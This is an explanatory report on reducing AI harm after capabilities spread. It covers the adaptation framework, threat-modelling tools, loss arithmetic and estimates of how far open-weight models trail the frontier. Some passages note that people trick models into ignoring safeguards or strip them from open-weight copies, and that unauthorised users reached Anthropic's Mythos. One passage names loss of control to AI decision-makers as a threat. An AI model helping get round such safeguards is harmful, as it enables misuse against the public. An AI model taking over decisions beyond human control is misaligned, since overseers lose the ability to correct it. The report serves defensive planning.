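# Societal adaptation to advanced AI: reducing harm after a capability has spread

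## What the framework proposes and where it came from

Societal adaptation to advanced AI means reducing the harm AI systems do without changing the systems or who can use them. Organizations can adapt even if they have no say over what AI companies build or sell. A bank can train its staff to distrust a familiar voice on the phone, because software can now imitate voices, and a hospital can buy backup generators in case an AI-assisted attack takes down the power grid.

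Most proposals for managing the risks of the strongest AI systems concern what developers train a model to do, which requests it refuses and who may use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024; last revised January 2025) calls such measures capability-modifying interventions. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more users through sale, release, copying or cheaper training. The paper argues for putting more effort into reducing harm after diffusion.

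The framework defines adaptation as reducing the expected negative impacts of AI while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". "Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability. "Holding fixed" distinguishes adaptation from other measures and doesn't imply that nobody will restrict capabilities or their spread. Suppose a million people already have a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails. Adaptation would reduce the damage done by the few criminals among them. Taking the model away from half of the million would also reduce the damage, but that would be a capability-modifying intervention.

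Some adaptation happens without a plan. Pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom fell partly because pedestrians became more careful, though speed limits and road-safety campaigns also helped. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI to require a good deal of deliberate adaptation. They note that adapting to a technology ordinarily includes making the most of its benefits, but they do not cover that part.

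### Five stages, and where a measure can act

Bernardi and colleagues describe how an AI system leads to damage as a chain of five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message for one recipient, usually posing as someone the recipient trusts.

A company develops a general-purpose model that can write fluent, personal messages. The model becomes available to many users, including a criminal. The criminal uses it to write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if one of the messages works and the criminal gains access to the manufacturer's sensitive files. The impact is whatever follows from that. In the example, the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

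Each type of intervention comes just before the stage it is meant to prevent or reduce. Before development, a company could decline to build a system with a dangerous capability, or train the system to refuse more harmful requests. Before diffusion, it could release the model gradually, or offer it only through an online interface where it can filter requests and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. These are the two capability-modifying types, and the other three are adaptation.

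*Avoidance* comes before the use and makes it harder or less worthwhile. The arms manufacturer could make its staff's names and contact details hard to find. Governments could make the attempt riskier by building institutions that credibly threaten to punish it.

*Defence* lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds once someone makes it. The manufacturer could install tools that flag suspicious emails and train its staff to spot phishing. It could also limit the most sensitive files to very few people, who would need a colleague's approval to open them.

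*Remedy* reduces the harm after the theft has happened. The manufacturer could keep false and misleading documents on its servers, so that the buyer cannot rely on what it bought. Governments could give engineers less reason to work for the foreign buyer, since a stolen design is often of little use without the engineers' unwritten knowledge. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language post by one of the framework's authors, uses the example of ordinary people who lose their login details and then their money, for whom the remedy is insurance or compensation.

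A measure's category depends on which link in the chain it weakens, so its timing can be misleading. Bernardi and colleagues count criminal punishment as avoidance, even though it comes after the damage, because its main effect is to discourage the next attempt. The manufacturer plants its false documents long before any theft, but they are a remedy because they do nothing until a thief has them.

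Real cases have many causal steps, and the authors accept that one case can fit the chain of stages in several equally valid ways. The term "use" covers any operation of an AI system that could cause harm, including operation by people who mean well and, in some cases, operation that no human user directs.

### From the Misuse Chain to adaptation

The framework grew out of work on a narrower problem. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) studied the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They divided the process into three steps, which they named the Misuse Chain. First, an offender needs the capabilities to do harm, and society can modify those capabilities. The misuse then causes harm, which society can mitigate. Afterwards, society can respond by punishing the offender, compensating victims or changing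 the rules.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary that the Centre for the Governance of AI published in August 2023, Anderljung and Hazell advised developers and policymakers to prefer the two later steps where possible, since measures there tend to interfere less with good uses. They considered restrictions on capabilities justified when the potential harm is especially large, when measures at other stages do too little alone, or when the restriction can be narrowly targeted. They expected such cases to become more common.

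Anderljung and Hazell used spear phishing as one of their case studies and found that restrictions worked rather poorly against it. A phishing email can read just like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would often refuse to write marketing emails too. Detecting AI-written text did not help much either. A detector OpenAI had recently produced caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. They still saw some value in logging suspicious requests, but concluded that the most effective measures might be those that screen out fraudulent messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

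On this one example, the 2023 paper had already reached the 2024 paper's starting point. The later paper, whose senior author is Markus Anderljung, is about what society can do once a capability has spread, and this change of question led to two changes in the scheme. First, the scheme now covers accidents as well as misuse. The Misuse Chain had no place for one of the 2024 paper's three worked examples, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient and no one intends harm.

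The other change is that avoidance in the 2024 framework includes control over the things besides AI that an offender needs. Someone who wants to poison people needs chemicals as well as a recipe, and someone who wants to flood a social network with propaganda needs accounts that look genuine. Anderljung and Hazell had grouped these things with the AI model under "capabilities".

| Measure | Misuse Chain (2023) | Adaptation framework (2024) |
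|---|---|---|
| Filtering what a model will write or draw | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying |
| Identity checks for social media accounts | Modify capabilities | Avoidance |
| Controls on the chemicals needed to make a toxin | Modify capabilities | Avoidance |
| Prosecuting offenders | Respond | Avoidance |
| Flagging suspected phishing emails | Mitigate harm | Defence |
| Compensating victims | Respond | Remedy |

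The chemicals entry applies the 2024 definition of avoidance to a case from the 2023 paper. The authors placed the other entries themselves.

The change matters in practice because a government can still control chemicals after a model has leaked onto the internet, but can no longer do much about the model. The newer scheme groups together everything that remains possible at that point, which is what a planner facing a widespread capability needs to know. However, it no longer makes plain, as the older grouping did, that checks on chemical orders and checks on AI users share a drawback, which is that honest customers have to pass them too.

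The new scheme did not replace the old one. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 paper, still treats limits on non-AI inputs as capability restrictions. Its example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences. Other papers classify the same measure differently. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which builds on the 2024 paper but aims to measure how prepared a whole country is, lists it as a sign of "adaptive capacity". *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) applies that framework's method to companies and to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures into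 those that help a society resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock. It puts DNA screening under "resist" and keeps "adapt" for changes that leave society less vulnerable next time. The meaning of "adaptation" therefore varies across this literature, and this report uses the 2024 paper's meaning throughout.

### Three reasons, and how they have fared

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why capability-modifying interventions are not enough on their own: they become less feasible as more people are able to build capable systems, safeguards fail, and restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Events since the paper appeared have supported some of these reasons more than others.

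The claim that safeguards fail has held up best. According to the paper, some developers release models without safeguards, users with a copy of a model can remove them cheaply, other users trick a model into ignoring them, and thieves or leakers may pass the model on. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the report by Bengio and colleagues, says technical safeguards are improving but people can still get round them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, are the most exposed. Bengio and colleagues also cite security analyses by AI companies in which criminals and state-linked groups used AI tools to help with real cyber operations, so any safeguards on those tools did not stop these groups from using them.

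Limits on access failed in a prominent case in 2026. On April 7 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, and said that it would release it only to a limited number of companies. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. They had not used it for cybersecurity purposes, according to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026), and Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. This was less serious than the theft that Bernardi and colleagues had in mind, because a company can shut intruders out of a service that it runs but cannot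 recall a stolen copy. Still, Anthropic seems to have lost control over access within a day, despite having strong reasons to be careful.

The argument from feasibility looks right for any fixed level of capability. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of disinformation and spam. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* recalls this precedent in discussing Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than was used for GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. Containing GPT-2's level of ability is no longer feasible. But Bernardi and colleagues concede that restrictions aimed at whichever models are strongest at the time may stay workable for longer. The limited release of Mythos fits that concession, even allowing for the break-in, because a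 single company could still withhold its best model from the general public for a time. How long such a decision matters depends on how soon someone else builds an equally capable model, and falling training costs make that happen sooner.

Restricting a capability is likely to hinder good uses too, but there are few measurements of how much. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model may hinder a bioterrorist, but it will certainly hinder students and scientists who study disease. Anderljung and Hazell explain that this is hard to avoid because developers often cannot tell good uses from bad ones. For example, a request for the best ways to break into a network may come from an attacker or from someone whose job is to secure it. TDWI's *What Dual Use Means for AI Development* (2026) adds that honest users feel the loss at once, while the harm that a restriction prevents is uncertain and diffuse.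 In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell listed estimates of this "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" as work for future researchers. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* also says there is limited comprehensive evidence on what open-weight advanced AI contributes to the economy and society.

The burden that restrictions place on honest people is a reason to prefer adaptation only if adaptation burdens them less, and some adaptive measures are burdensome too. Bernardi and colleagues suggest identity checks on social media to counter election manipulation, but such checks affect every user who would rather stay anonymous. They also note that laws against election interference must respect free speech. Adaptation probably burdens honest people less on average, because people who act late in the chain know more about the case in front of them, but each measure still has to be assessed separately.

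"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" works through three examples, election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, and lists possible measures of avoidance, defence and remedy for each. It explicitly takes no position on how likely or important these threats are, or on the merits of the measures. The lists are meant to help with brainstorming, and a footnote adds that a proper treatment would need vastly more detail. A measure's inclusion in the paper is therefore not evidence that it works. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues looked at a similar range of measures and found little concrete evidence on how well they work against AI risks.

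In a statement on possible adverse effects, Bernardi and colleagues worry mainly that some readers may take the paper as a call to put less weight on capability-modifying interventions. They consider these interventions crucial for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, and do not want developers to treat society's preparations as permission for risky releases.

### Staged release and the edge of the definition

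Staged release complicates the paper's distinction between the two kinds of measure. In a staged release, a developer makes a model available to a widening group of users instead of to everyone at once. Bernardi and colleagues list this as a diffusion intervention, on the capability-modifying side, but they also include it among their nine recommendations for helping society adapt.

By their definition, staged release is not adaptation, because it changes who has a capability on a given date. They recommend it because it gives everyone else more time to adapt. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between frontier models and the models that have already spread an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do. Some gap exists whatever developers decide, but staged release can lengthen it.

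The Mythos release shows how closely the two kinds of measure can be linked. Keeping the model from the public was an intervention on diffusion. If a company with access then used the model to find and repair flaws in its own software, the repair would be defence. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours this arrangement, which it calls defender-first access, but warns that blanket or permanent limits could centralise power and leave society less resilient.

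Watermarks also fall on both sides of the line. A developer that hides a statistical signature in its model's output has modified the model, and a social media platform that looks for the signature and labels posts containing it is defending its users. Neither step achieves much without the other. Anderljung and Hazell used the term "amend" for steps like the developer's, which leave misuse possible but make it easier to deal with later. Bernardi and colleagues don't use the term and note only that a measure can occasionally act at several points in the chain.

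When it is unclear whether a measure counts as adaptation, it helps to compare what AI each person can access before and after it. If that has changed, the measure modifies capabilities or their diffusion, even if it also helps people adapt. A planner who classifies staged release as adaptation risks counting six months of delay as six months of protection. If nobody has repaired the software or trained the staff by the time access widens, the delay has only postponed the harm.

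## Mapping the route from use to harm

Before deciding which software to repair or which staff to train, a planner has to work out how a capability would lead to harm. A threat model describes one route from the capability to harm. Bernardi and colleagues suggest starting with a use, an initial harm or an impact, then filling in the other steps. An organisation with something to protect will usually find it easiest to start with the harm, because it knows more about what it could lose than about who might attack it.

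The paper's example starts from unauthorised access to a sensitive computer system. The planner works backwards to list the uses of AI that could lead to it, such as a criminal sending fraudulent messages to staff or an employee misusing a legitimate login. The planner then lists what an intruder could do next, such as stealing data or disrupting a power station. Each path from a use of AI, through the unauthorised access, to an impact is one threat model.

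Safety engineers draw the same shape and call it a bow-tie diagram. The knot in the middle is the moment when someone loses control of a hazard, for example when gas escapes from a pipe. Lines connect the knot to causes on the left and consequences on the right, and the engineer draws barriers across them. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* defines a barrier as something that prevents an uncontrolled release of energy or reduces the harm it does to people. The diagram makes it easy to spot a line with no barrier or a barrier on which many lines depend.

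### Choosing the initial harm

Bernardi and colleagues define an initial harm as, roughly, an event that would by default leave someone worse off or violate their rights. Because of the words "by default", a customer whose bank repays a stolen sum in full has still suffered an initial harm. Several events along one route can fit this definition, so the planner has to pick one. They say this choice is even more a matter of stipulation for accidents.

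The choice of initial harm determines which measures count as defence and which as remedy. In the paper's cyberterrorism example, the initial harm is damage to infrastructure such as the power grid, so a hospital's backup generator is a remedy. The hospital's planner might instead treat the ventilators stopping as the initial harm, which would make the generator a defence.

Suppose a fraudster uses software to imitate a director's voice and tells an accounts clerk to make an urgent payment. The clerk believes the caller and sends the money.

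| Measure | If the initial harm is the clerk believing the caller | If the initial harm is the money leaving the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff to doubt familiar voices | Defence | Defence |
| Requiring a second person to approve the payment | Remedy | Defence |
| Having the bank recall the payment | Remedy | Remedy |

Organisations can validly choose different events as the initial harm, but they can compare their defences only if they choose the same one. A company that seems to have plenty of defence and no remedy may have placed the initial harm late in the chain. It helps to choose a point where responsibility passes to another organisation, such as when money leaves the company's account and the company then depends on its bank.

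### Phases and factors

Road safety researchers had to sort their measures in a similar way half a century ago. William Haddon Jr., a physician who led the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), thought of injury as the result of energy reaching the body in amounts or at rates it cannot withstand. This let him look for places to interrupt the process, as doctors do with an infection. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) divided the process into three phases. Barriers that keep pedestrians away from traffic work before the event, seat belts and signposts that give way when a car hits them work during it, and ambulances and trauma surgeons work afterwards.

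As in the adaptation framework, a measure belongs to the phase in which it takes effect, so an airbag belongs to the event phase even though it was fitted years earlier. A court judgment for drunk driving can act in two phases. A fine is avoidance, because it discourages future offences, while an order to pay the victim's medical bills is a remedy. A planner should list the two effects separately.

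Haddon's phases correspond to avoidance, defence and remedy only if we treat the injury as the initial harm. Treating the crash as the initial harm makes the airbag a remedy rather than a defence.

Haddon also crossed the phases with the factors that contribute to an injury, and the resulting grid is known as the Haddon matrix. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* (2017) describes a version with three factors: people, equipment and environment. Barnett, Balicer and colleagues (2005), in *The Application of the Haddon Matrix to Public Health Readiness*, split the environment into physical and social, which makes four. Here is how the fraudulent phone call might look in that form, with the payment as the initial harm:

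| Phase | Person at risk | Agent (the call) | Physical and technical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The director posts fewer recordings online | The phone company blocks callers who fake their number | The company keeps direct phone lines off its website | Courts punish voice fraud |
| During | The clerk rings the director back on a known number | Software flags a synthetic voice | The payment system demands a second approval | Managers praise staff who query an urgent order |
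| After | The clerk reports the payment at once | The company keeps the recording as evidence | The bank can freeze the payment | Nobody punishes the clerk for owning up |

A technical team would probably put little in the last column. If staff expect trouble for keeping a director waiting, the clerk may never call back.

Barnett and colleagues filled in the matrix for two hypothetical emergencies, an outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS and a "dirty bomb", an explosive packed with radioactive material. They argue that a problem that looks hopeless in one phase may be manageable in another. For example, sheltering a whole population at home during an outbreak is far easier if people already know what that involves and have supplies. By comparing the two completed matrices, they also identified preparations that would help in both emergencies, such as clear public communication and spare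 capacity. This kind of comparison is useful to anyone who has to address many threat models with a single budget. However, Barnett and colleagues did not test whether health departments that use the matrix make better plans.

### Haddon's ten strategies

In *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies*, Haddon (1973) set out ten ways to reduce the damage a hazard does. The table applies them to AI, treating the model as the hazard. The right-hand column gives the stage that each measure comes just before.

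| Haddon's strategy | Example for AI | Acts before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not create the hazard | A company decides against building a model that can design toxins | Development |
| 2. Create less of it | A company leaves detailed virology out of the training data | Development |
| 3. Prevent its release | A company keeps a finished model in-house | Diffusion |
| 4. Change the speed or spread of its release | A company releases a model in stages | Diffusion |
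| 5. Keep it apart, in time or space, from whatever needs protection | An employer takes staff contact details off its website | Use |
| 6. Put a barrier in between | An email filter blocks fraudulent messages | Initial harm |
| 7. Change the hazard's basic qualities | A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests | Development |
| 8. Make whatever is at risk harder to damage | A company repairs flaws in its software | Initial harm |
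| 9. Start countering the damage | A bank freezes a stolen payment | Impact |
| 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Engineers rebuild a damaged system from backups | Impact |

Half of Haddon's strategies modify capabilities or their diffusion, and the other half are adaptation. Only the fifth strategy is avoidance. Most of the hazards Haddon studied have no intentions, so nobody can deter them. He did apply his list to deliberate harm, including in a case study of a mob damaging the White House, but a list of ways to control energy has no obvious place for deterrents such as the threat of prison.

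A planner who has no say over the model can go through the list again, treating the attack as the hazard. The first strategy then means preventing anyone from placing the fraudulent call, and the second could mean limiting how many calls one account can make in an hour. Both strategies now count as avoidance. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, value the first strategy because it makes people question hazards they had assumed were inevitable.

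The list can also help planners find neglected parts of a plan. In *Materials-Handling Hazard Controls*, Jensen, Patton and colleagues (2005) asked engineering students to find workplace examples of the first nine strategies. The students found plenty of engineering and behavioural controls but struggled to find examples of the ninth, limiting damage that has already begun. This was one class working mainly from one textbook, but a company that thinks of safety as preventing accidents could easily overlook the same strategy.

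### The cyber kill chain

The cyber kill chain, which the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011, is a computer security model made for opponents who plan ahead. It divides an intrusion into seven steps. The intruder studies the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a flaw to make it run, secures lasting access, sets up a channel for sending commands, and finally carries out the goal of the attack, such as stealing files.

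If the initial harm is unauthorised access, the first three steps are part of the use, and the harm occurs when the malicious file runs. Repairing the flaw beforehand is a defence, while cutting the command channel is a remedy, because the intruder is already inside. The kill chain appeals to defenders because an intruder has to complete every step, so breaking any one of them stops that attempt. However, it describes an outsider breaking in with malicious software, and a dishonest employee with a valid password can skip most of the steps. This is a good reason to draw the bow-tie first and use the kill chain to fill in one of its lines.

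### What such measures achieved on the roads

Road safety has the best long-run evidence on measures of this kind. In 1960, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks on US roads, over 662 billion miles of driving. In 2012, 21,696 died over 2,653 billion miles. The number of miles driven had quadrupled, and the death rate per mile had fallen by 81%.

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) divided this fall into two parts. Vehicle safety technology and greater seat belt use cut the risk of death by 56%, and all other factors cut it by 57%. The remaining risks multiply, so the overall risk was 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19% of the 1960 level.

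The vehicle figure is the more reliable of the two because it rests on NHTSA's evaluations of individual technologies, which typically compared the crash records of vehicles built just before and just after a change. The figure for everything else is the remainder, so it includes the effects of safer roads, drunk-driving laws and better emergency medicine. It also includes the effects of a shrinking share of young drivers and a move from the countryside to cities, neither of which was a safety measure.

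A later NHTSA report, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved over 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. It attributes 64% of these to federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all the lives saved. The technologies cost about $1 trillion and produced benefits of $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion excluding the value assigned to lost quality of life and premature death.

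Measures that protect people during a crash saved most of the lives. For the passenger-car standards, they accounted for 17,181 of the 19,477 lives saved in 2019, or 88%. Measures that prevent crashes accounted for the other 12%, up from about 2% in 1999.

These figures measure the effect of the equipment, not how much Haddon's way of thinking contributed to it. In *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon’s Matrix, and Road Safety*, Davis credits standards based on Haddon's approach with saving 328,551 lives from 1960 to 2002. But that number is an earlier NHTSA total for all the technologies, and it includes people saved by lap belts in 1960, long before Haddon published his strategies.

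Baker and Haddon had argued for passive protection, meaning measures that work without any effort from the person they protect, and the evidence in 1974 supported them. A series of professionally made television messages had not increased seat-belt use. Most drivers found ways round the reminder buzzers, and even in cars that would not start until the belts were fastened, almost half the drivers were not wearing them. But the only abrupt improvement in Kahane's measure of vehicle risk came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws requiring belt use led millions of people to wear belts that had been in their cars for years.

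Differences between cars and AI weaken the comparison. A few manufacturers build the cars, a regulator can tell them what to install, and drivers benefit from leaving the airbag in place. A criminal, however, benefits from removing an AI model's safeguards. Banks, hospitals and software companies therefore have to maintain the protections, and no single regulator oversees them all. Road safety still shows that measures late in the chain can prevent a large share of the harm while use of the technology keeps growing.

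### Multiplying the three factors

Avoidance, defence and remedy each reduce a different number in a simple product:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose criminals attempt voice fraud 10,000 times in a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $1 million. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the loss per success, the expected loss falls by seven eighths, to 5,000 × 0.01 × $2,500, or $125,000.

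The order of the measures doesn't change the total, but it affects how valuable each one looks. The first halving saves $500,000, the second $250,000 and the third $125,000. Anyone who assesses a measure as if it were the only one will overestimate what it adds.

Kahane's model uses the same kind of arithmetic. If 1,000 drivers died in head-on collisions with other vehicles in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would have reduced the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point seat belts would have cut those by 42%, to 510. Airbags, which reduce the risk to belted drivers by a further 25.3%, would have left about 381.

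### Where the product misleads

AI can also increase the number of attempts, which the formula seems to treat as something that can only fall. If cheap voice imitation lets the same criminals make eight times as many calls, the loss rises from $125,000 back to $1 million, and all three measures together have only kept it at its original level.

A rise in attempts can also weaken the defences. An automatic filter that stops half of all fraudulent payments may still stop half as attempts increase. But a team that can examine 100 suspicious payments a day will check every one when there are 80, and only a tenth when there are 1,000. The chance that an attempt succeeds then depends on the number of attempts, and a planner who assumes it stays at 1% will be too optimistic.

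An expected loss also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as 200 frauds of $5,000 each. A company can treat the frauds as a routine cost, but the $1 billion loss could destroy it.

Another mistake is to assume that layers of protection fail independently. If two checks each miss 10% of fraudulent payments and their failures are unrelated, 1% of those payments get past both, or 100 out of 10,000. But if the clerk and the manager both judge a request by the sound of the director's voice, an imitation that fools one will probably fool the other. If the manager misses 60% of what the clerk missed, 600 of the 10,000 get through.

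The second layer's failure rate should be measured on the cases that got past the first. Kahane's figures meet this condition because NHTSA measured each new technology in vehicles that already had the earlier ones. A company that has tested its staff training and its approval rule separately cannot simply multiply the two failure rates.

Layers in different phases can fail together too. In both of the emergencies Barnett and colleagues invented, worried callers overwhelm the mobile phone network, so any response that depends on phones would fail when people needed it. An attack on the power grid could disable card payments, phone masts and water pumps at once, even though a plan might list them as three separate remedies.

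Finally, attackers change their route. Kahane could work out what an extra layer would save without asking how the hazard would respond, because a tree does not move when someone puts a guardrail in front of it. Suppose that criminals succeed with 2% of fraudulent emails and 1% of fraudulent calls, so they send only emails. A new filter cuts the success rate for emails to 0.5%. By the formula, the loss should fall from $1 million to $250,000. If the criminals switch to the phone and make just as many attempts, it falls only to $500,000.

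This gives planners a reason to favour measures that cover many routes at once. Baker and Haddon similarly warned against choosing measures according to which causes matter most, because a good guardrail saves lives whether the driver was drunk or inexperienced, or the brakes failed. Requiring a second approval for large payments also works whether the request comes by fraudulent email, cloned voice or forged letter, provided that the second person checks it independently.

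Attackers can also change their target. If one bank's new checks drive fraudsters to another bank's customers, the first bank will record a success, but national losses may hardly change. A government that relies on each bank's own figures would count the fraud as prevented at the first bank and treat the second bank's losses as unrelated.

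## Estimating how long before a capability is widely available

Repairing software and training staff take time, so anyone planning them needs to estimate roughly when attackers will have the capability. New AI capabilities usually appear first in the models of a few rich companies and reach other people later. In 2026 most estimates of this delay fell between two and seven months, depending on the capability and how researchers measured the delay.

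### Why capabilities spread late, and then quickly

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the delay with a small model:

p = f(i)

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power to train an AI system, and *p* is the system's performance, such as its accuracy on a test. The function *f* describes how efficiently spending produces performance. This efficiency improves when chips perform more calculations per dollar and when algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result.

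An improvement in *f* has two effects. The access effect is that any given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget buys more performance. Since this includes the biggest budgets, the leaders keep advancing as small developers reach the leaders' earlier level. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

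Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a certain image-recognition score every nine months. Together, these trends would make training about 160 times cheaper over four years. The cost of reaching that score fell slightly more than that, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

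Suppose a model cost $100 million to train, and the cost of training an equivalent falls at the same rate, about 3.6-fold a year. Someone with $10,000 would have to wait more than seven years to train one. A rival with a third of the original budget would have to wait about ten months. If that rival then publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters), the person with $10,000 has the capability after ten months too.

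The basic model leaves out the publication of model weights, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, but this matters more to a planner than anything else in the example. A planner usually needs to track how far the best developer that publishes its weights lags behind the leading companies. This lag grows when the leaders increase their spending faster than others or keep their algorithms secret, and theft can end it suddenly.

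The leaders also lose their advantage when extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Voice imitation may be close to such a ceiling. Once a cloned voice fools nearly every listener, a better model adds little, and everyone else can catch up.

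### A moving frontier and a fixed threshold

The access effect applies to what Toner calls fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The frontier is a different kind of target because it keeps advancing.

It is easy to confuse whether open-weight models will catch up with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service, with when a given capability will become public. If open-weight models always stayed exactly four months behind, the gap would never close, but everything the best closed models can do today would be public in four months.

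Using a capability gets cheaper as well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that takes $10,000 of computing today would cost about $770 after one year, $59 after two, and $10 after about 2.7. At $10, attackers would find it worthwhile to target corner shops as well as banks.

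The 13-fold figure is an average, and the estimated date depends heavily on it. If the price fell fourfold a year instead, the same attack would take five years to reach $10. Some prices have fallen much faster than the average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

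### From the adaptation buffer to usable time

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when experts can clearly forecast a capability, which can be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. In 2025 Toner argued that the buffer had already begun for the ability to help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's tests suggested that its models were close to having that ability.

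The open-weight lag is only part of the buffer, because preparation can begin before a company launches a capability. A planner who foresees the capability six months before launch has six months more to prepare than one who first hears of it at launch and has only the lag. This is why Toner recommends better forecasting as well as modest delays to release.

Forecasting is difficult, partly because a model's overall performance can rise smoothly while a particular capability appears abruptly. Forecasts based on smooth trends have also been wrong. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. If a dangerous capability required completing tasks four times as long as current models could manage, it would be 16 months away at the November rate and about nine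 at the February rate. Two models that AISI reported on afterwards substantially exceeded both trends.

Much of the buffer goes on preparation:

usable time = adaptation buffer − time to plan − time to deploy

Usable time is how long an organisation can wait before it must start preparing. Suppose a hospital group expects a buffer of twelve months, and needs three to choose a backup system and seven to install it. Its usable time is two months. If installation takes fifteen months instead, its usable time is minus six months. Even if the group starts today, its hospitals will be exposed for six months, so it should look for a cruder system that it can install sooner.

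Deployment time should be counted until the measure protects the people it is meant for. If a software company publishes a patch within days but a customer takes four months to install it, the deployment time for that customer is more than four months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

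Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, on 3 December, so it was then 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 days behind by 3 December. Among the earlier models that Raschka lists, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

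The release figure is more useful for planning because it shows how soon a capability can arrive. The later figure measures how out of date open-weight models are on a particular day, and it drops again with the next strong release.

On Epoch AI's own index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026. The average gap in score was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

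Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag, 4.4 months, from different data. It uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models that length doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

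Mozilla also found that the task length for open-weight models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Two fitted curves are weak evidence for this projection, and Epoch AI's list of results, *Open-weight models*, doesn't support it. Epoch estimated the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

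These estimates differ partly because they measure slightly different things. Raschka's headline figures describe single models, while Epoch's is an average over several. The choice of tests also matters. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* replaced one index with another and got a noticeably different curve. Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have trailed American models by seven months on average since 2023, but Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four months to fourteen. A planner who prepares for the average will often be late, so it is safer to plan for the short end of that range.

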